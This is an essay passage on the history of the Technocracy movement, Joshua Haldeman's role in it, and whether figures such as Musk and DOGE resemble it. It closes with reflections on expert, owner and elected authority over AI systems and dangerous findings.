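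Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist who also invests in AI, responded that money would stop mattering "only if the politics permits this great abundance". Lichtenberg traces this view to a 2024 essay in which Khosla warned that AI could let a small elite thrive while everyone else faced economic instability. Khosla has proposed a UBI for people who lose their jobs. Lichtenberg notes that both men have a financial interest in persuading people that AI will transform the economy. Khosla's point still holds, because a machine's output goes first to its owner and reaches other people only through law or custom.

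IEET's *1930s Post-Scarcity Dreams*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, quotes a 1934 bulletin from the Continental Committee, a group of original Technocrats who had broken with Scott. Its members hoped to prove to people that scarcity would end "as soon as they willed it". Scott's organisation instead treated distribution as a calculation. Under its plan, the Continental Control would decide how much energy to hold back for construction and public services before dividing the rest equally, so the more it held back, the smaller everyone's share would be. Citizens could influence whether blue or brown coats were made by how they spent their certificates, but they would have no vote on whether to produce more coats or build more dams.

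### The guaranteed income that Americans did get

Fear of machines helped to win a guaranteed income in the 1930s, but only for older workers. Ciafone traces the idea behind it to the decades before the Depression, when unions and reformers protested that industry was throwing older workers on the "industrial scrap heap". A speaker at the Ohio labour federation's 1921 convention used the image to argue for state pensions. Abraham Epstein, who drafted a pension bill for Pennsylvania that year, wrote that industry discarded ageing workers as it discarded worn-out machinery. Socialists, philanthropists and even some industrialists accepted this diagnosis. When the Depression made the need urgent, the diagnosis strengthened the case for Social Security, the federal system of old-age insurance that Congress created in 1935.

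Ciafone describes older Americans as the largest group in the country to have won a guaranteed income from the state. Ciafone claims only that the fear of technological unemployment contributed to this, and the Depression was also a major cause.

Social Security operated within the price system, paying dollars that pensioners could save or give to their grandchildren. Like the Technate's retirement at 45, it was meant to release people from work, and its supporters hoped younger workers would take the jobs retirees left. But it was far from universal. Ciafone notes that it treated certain kinds of waged industrial work as deserving and left other people unprotected. The 1935 Act excluded farm labourers and domestic servants.

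## Are today's technology leaders heirs of Technocracy?

Some of today's technology leaders share Technocracy's distrust of elected government and its faith in technical skill. There is little evidence that they took these views from Howard Scott's movement, and they disagree with it about ownership. Scott wanted to abolish profit and private control of industry, whereas most of these leaders are powerful because they control companies. The case for a direct link rests almost entirely on Elon Musk's maternal grandfather, Joshua Haldeman.

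### Joshua Haldeman and the Canadian ban

Haldeman (1902–1974) was a Saskatchewan chiropractor whose family lost its farm to the banks. *Doctor Strange* (Lorinc, 2025) reports that in 1934 he chaired a local association of the Co-operative Commonwealth Federation, a new left-wing party. Two years later he joined Technocracy Inc., which made him its research director for Saskatchewan and sent him to recruit farmers. In *The Failed Ideas That Drive Elon Musk* (2025), the Harvard historian Jill Lepore calls him the movement's leader in Canada, though the post Lorinc describes covered only Saskatchewan.

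Howard Scott had been promoting Technocracy's ideas for some fifteen years before Joshua Haldeman, Elon Musk's grandfather, joined the movement. People sometimes wrongly call Haldeman its founder. In January 2025 a post on X shared a photograph that supposedly showed Haldeman outside a Technocracy office. Duke (2025), in *Photo Does NOT Show Elon Musk's Grandfather Joshua Haldeman At Technocracy Office*, found older copies of the picture, all of which named the man as Scott.

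The Canadian government banned Technocracy Inc. in June 1940, along with the Communist Party, the Jehovah's Witnesses and other groups. Prime Minister Mackenzie King told the House of Commons that the organisation aimed to overthrow the government by force. Argyle (2018) writes in *The Last Utopians* that nobody presented evidence that it had advocated violence. Scott attributed the ban to his plan for "total conscription", under which the state would conscript money and industry as well as men. His delegates had presented the plan to a meeting of municipalities in Saskatchewan less than three weeks before the ban. The government lifted the ban in October 1943 without explanation, and was still withholding some of the files more than sixty years later.

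Some members carried on under another name. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police's *Monthly Intelligence Report* (1942) describes a "Canadians For Victory Committee", run in Toronto mainly by former Technocrats. The committee's pamphlet on total conscription copied much of its wording from Technocracy's American publications. The police had heard of a branch in Regina, Haldeman's home city, but he had left the movement by then.

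Haldeman had openly defied the ban with a newspaper advertisement that called it a "tactical political blunder" and said that Technocracy opposed Nazism, Fascism and Communism. Weeks later American officials turned him back at the border as he set out on a speaking tour, and police arrested him in Vancouver. Lepore and Lorinc report that a court convicted him, and Lepore says the sentence was a fine or two months in jail. Argyle says the court acquitted him of belonging to an illegal organisation. Both accounts may be right, because the fine appears to have been for publishing a statement, a separate offence. Duke found no account of the arrest to support the X post's claim that police had arrested him as a Hitler sympathiser.

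After Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, Technocracy's American leaders declared their support for the Soviets. Haldeman, a committed anti-communist, resigned in protest and later accused them of "conspiring against the British Empire". He then joined the Social Credit Party and became its national chairman. This was also a change of doctrine, since Technocracy Inc. had dismissed social credit as a way of keeping the price system alive.

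Social Credit's leaders blamed Jewish financiers for western Canada's troubles. When Haldeman denied in 1947 that the party was antisemitic, a local rabbi replied in print that Haldeman's speeches had been full of antisemitic talk. Haldeman gave up politics in 1949, after losing several elections, and moved his family to South Africa the next year. Lorinc says he went for adventure and a milder climate. Haldeman told an Afrikaner newspaper that the government's attitude had encouraged him to settle there. The government was then introducing apartheid, and in 1951 he defended its racial policies in a Regina newspaper.

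### What Musk could have inherited

Haldeman died in a plane crash in January 1974, when Musk was two (Lorinc says three), so any influence must have come through Musk's family or Haldeman's writing. The stories Musk repeats about Haldeman concern his courage. "Risk energized him," Musk told his biographer, Walter Isaacson. Ravitch (2023) quotes the journalist Joshua Benton, who pointed out that Isaacson gave Haldeman only a page and a half and presented him as a source of Musk's love of danger.

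The family also remembered Haldeman's politics. Musk stayed with relatives in Saskatchewan after leaving South Africa in 1989. His uncle Scott Haldeman later wrote an article that mentions Joshua's work for Technocracy and credits him with "national and international stature as a political economist". Townley, who teaches international security at the University of Portsmouth, reasonably concludes that Musk probably knows about the movement. But people often know a grandparent's politics without sharing them, and none of these writers quotes Musk crediting Technocracy with any of his ideas.

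Calling Musk an heir of Technocracy can mean that he inherited its ideas, that his ideas merely resemble the movement's, wherever he found them, or that similar conditions in the 1930s and the 2020s led people to similar ideas independently. A letter or an interview in which Musk discussed Technocracy would help to show that he inherited the movement's ideas. Similarities between his ideas and Scott's, however many, would not show this, because people often reach the same idea separately.

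Haldeman's career makes it less likely that Musk inherited his ideas from Technocracy. Haldeman abandoned the movement thirty years before Musk was born and spent much of his later life writing about international conspiracies. If Musk did absorb his grandfather's politics, he is more likely to have absorbed these later views than a plan to replace money with energy certificates.

### How close is the resemblance?

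Lepore mostly argues that today's technology leaders resemble the Technocrats. Her main example is the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office that Musk led under President Trump in 2025. She finds much of what DOGE attempted in Technocracy's manuals of the early 1930s, and quotes their proposals to make the postal service more efficient and to abolish 90 per cent of the courts.

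Some of her other examples concern Haldeman more than Technocracy. She compares Musk's phrase "woke mind virus" with Haldeman's warnings of "mass mind conditioning", and notes that Haldeman called for a financial watchdog to fight government waste. Haldeman wrote both the warnings and the proposal in South Africa, long after he had left the movement. The banking comparison fails because Haldeman wrote that people did not need banks, whereas Musk founded an online financial company, X.com, and made a fortune when eBay bought the business it had become.

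DOGE and the manuals both treated government as a machine with too many parts. But the Technocrats wanted to close agencies so that one organisation of engineers could run the whole economy, including the work of private firms, whereas DOGE cut the government and left industry with its owners. Townley reports that in February 2025 Musk defended DOGE by complaining that America had "rule of the bureaucracy as opposed to rule of the people", but Scott's organisation thought that rule by the people was itself a mistake.

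Townley compares the map of the Technate, which took in Canada, Greenland, Mexico and part of Central America, with the Trump administration's talk in 2025 of merging Canada with the United States. This is weak evidence of a connection, because Americans have proposed annexing Canada since the eighteenth century. Townley also sets out the differences fairly. Musk's companies depend on private enterprise, the administration does not want to abolish money, and Trump believes that politicians like him should run the country.

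Cebalo, in the Brooklyn Rail, thinks the Silicon Valley figures Peter Thiel, Curtis Yarvin and Alex Karp share Scott's central belief that society can be measured and steered by numbers. Thiel, a venture capitalist, wrote in 2009 that he no longer thought freedom and democracy were compatible. Yarvin, a writer whose start-up Thiel's firm funded, wants a monarch to run the state as a chief executive runs a corporation. Karp heads Palantir, which analyses data for the American military and immigration authorities, and argues that technology companies and the state should merge. Cebalo adds that the old Technocrats could barely collect the numbers, whereas companies now record much of what people do online.

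This resemblance is stronger than the one between the maps, because it concerns how these men think society works, but Cebalo sometimes overstates it. For example, he notes that the investor Balaji Srinivasan imagines loyal citizens dressed in grey, as Scott's followers were. But Srinivasan wants technology's supporters to leave existing countries and found small territories, while Scott wanted a single state for the whole continent.

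Cebalo also likens Thiel's praise of monopoly to the Technocrats' wish to centralise industry. Both would put an industry under one organisation, but for opposite reasons. Veblen complained that businessmen hold down output for profit, as economists say monopolies do, and the Technocrats wanted a single organisation in order to remove the profit. Thiel defends monopoly as a source of progress within capitalism. Cebalo himself says today's technocrats want to save and steer capitalism. That makes them poor heirs to a movement that expected capitalism to collapse and planned to replace it.

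### Similar conditions

If the ideas are partly alike but were not handed down, similar conditions might explain them. Economic hardship is a poor explanation, because Technocracy grew during a slump, while Cebalo expects today's version to last only as long as technology shares keep rising.

Distrust of politicians fits better. Cebalo notes that trust in institutions is at a historic low, and Townley contrasts this with the faith in government that the New Deal revived. When governments seem unable to build or fix things and engineers visibly can, letting engineers make more of the decisions looks attractive, which helps explain why the public might listen to technology leaders. Public distrust explains less about the leaders themselves, since business owners have usually wanted less government interference whether or not the public trusted government.

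### Must efficient government be regressive?

The question of inheritance matters little to Quinn Slobodian and Ben Tarnoff, who wrote the book *Muskism*. They treat Elon Musk as writers of the last century treated Henry Ford, as the example from which to work out a whole economic system. In *Elon Musk Is Reinventing Capitalism* (Bateman, Tarnoff and Slobodian, 2026), a podcast from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy institute, Tarnoff said that Musk sells self-reliance. He said a government buys Musk's rockets or satellite links to become more independent, and then depends on him. Slobodian gave the example of Starlink, the satellite internet service, which he said Musk had switched off for Ukrainian forces during an offensive in late 2022.

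Tarnoff was wary of historical parallels because they can reassure people that they have seen all this before. Slobodian was more willing to draw a general lesson about technocracy. He argued that methods that work for rockets and software produce inhumane results when applied to a society, whatever the goal, because they push aside consultation and compromise.

Jon Bateman, the host, challenged him and asked them to imagine a progressive president who wants to expand welfare but faces a deadlocked Congress and a slow bureaucracy. She might well want the pooled government data and loyal staff in every agency that DOGE had. Bateman also cited the "abundance" movement, whose centre-left supporters want government to build more and to give fewer people the power to block projects. He thought DOGE had been politically possible because people had learned that government was often ineffective.

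Tarnoff thought a progressive government could use some of the same technology if it stopped trying to run like a business and aimed to secure people's social rights. Slobodian accepted that digitising records could serve many purposes, but he could not imagine a good use for highly centralised databases. He wanted to spread ownership and decision-making, for example through local networks and data cooperatives.

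Bateman was right about efficiency. A government does not become more regressive by paying benefits in two days instead of two months, and Slobodian grants much of this in his concession about digitising records. But the president in Bateman's example also uses loyalists to get round Congress, which would be just as objectionable if they worked slowly. Her successor would also inherit the pooled data and might use it for purposes she opposed.

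### Experts, owners and elected governments

John Darvill, who led the Technocrats in British Columbia when Argyle interviewed him, defended the movement by saying that passengers do not vote on who should fly the plane. That is true, but skill is only part of the reason a pilot is in the cockpit. An airline hired her, a regulator created by law licensed her and can take the licence away, and the passengers chose where to go when they bought their tickets.

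Under rule by experts, people would have authority solely because of their knowledge. The Technate's directors would have owned none of the industries they ran, and only other experts could have appointed or removed them. Musk, by contrast, can decide what SpaceX builds because he controls the company, and an heir who inherited his shares would have the same right even without knowing anything about rockets. An elected government can also delegate decisions to experts, for example by passing a law that sets up a medicines regulator and limits its powers, but lawmakers can later change that law.

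Most of the leaders Cebalo discusses have power as owners or investors, even when they are also experts. Tarnoff credits SpaceX with cutting the cost of reaching orbit by more than 90 per cent, so Musk is very different from Veblen's absentee owner, who takes no part in production. But Musk's technical skill has made him a more powerful owner, whereas Scott thought such skill was a reason to take industry away from owners.

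DOGE is harder to classify. An elected president delegated its authority and could dismiss Musk, but Musk also owned companies that sold services to the government he was reorganising. A regulator in that position would normally have to sell the shares or leave the job.

The distinction also helps with decisions about dangerous knowledge. Suppose two AI companies use their models to find weaknesses in widely used cryptography. They tell the government and restrict access to the findings, but they continue the research even though a government agency has asked them to pause.

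The companies would need experts to understand what they had found and how dangerous it might be. But they could decide who saw the findings because they owned both the findings and the models, not because they had expertise. An equally able cryptographer at a university would have no say. The agency would not have delegated this authority to the companies either, since it could only make a request and they chose how to respond.

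Restricting access might still be the right decision, because publishing a weakness before anyone has fixed it can help attackers. Under a delegated system, a law would say who decides when to release such findings, and an independent body that can see the findings could review the decision. The companies might then restrict the same material, but they would have to justify it to someone who could overrule them.

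### If AI outperforms the engineers

Scott's argument implies that whoever best understands the machinery should hold power. If an AI system understands it better than any engineer, the argument no longer supports rule by engineers. Scott came close to this problem when he conceded that computers could do nearly everything in a corporation except find someone to ask them an intelligent question.

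The Technate's method of appointment, which relied on officers to recognise who did the work well, would also fail. Engineers who cannot follow an AI's reasoning can judge it only by its results. That may be enough for running a power grid, where everyone can see whether the lights stay on, but not for deciding whether to use the continent's energy for railways or hospitals, because people can agree about what each would achieve and still want different things.

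The owner of an AI company is in a much more secure position than its engineers, since ownership never depended on being the best engineer. Whoever controls an AI model can decide how to train it, what instructions to give it and who may use it. AI could therefore weaken the case for rule by engineers while giving the owners of AI companies more power.

An elected government could delegate work to an AI system, as it does to human experts. The government would need people who could check the system's work, legal authority to overrule it, and a practical way to replace it. Slobodian says that parts of the federal government are already building products from Musk's AI company, xAI, into their systems. If an agency could no longer work without a system that only its supplier could run, it would be in much the same position as the Ukrainian forces that relied on Starlink.
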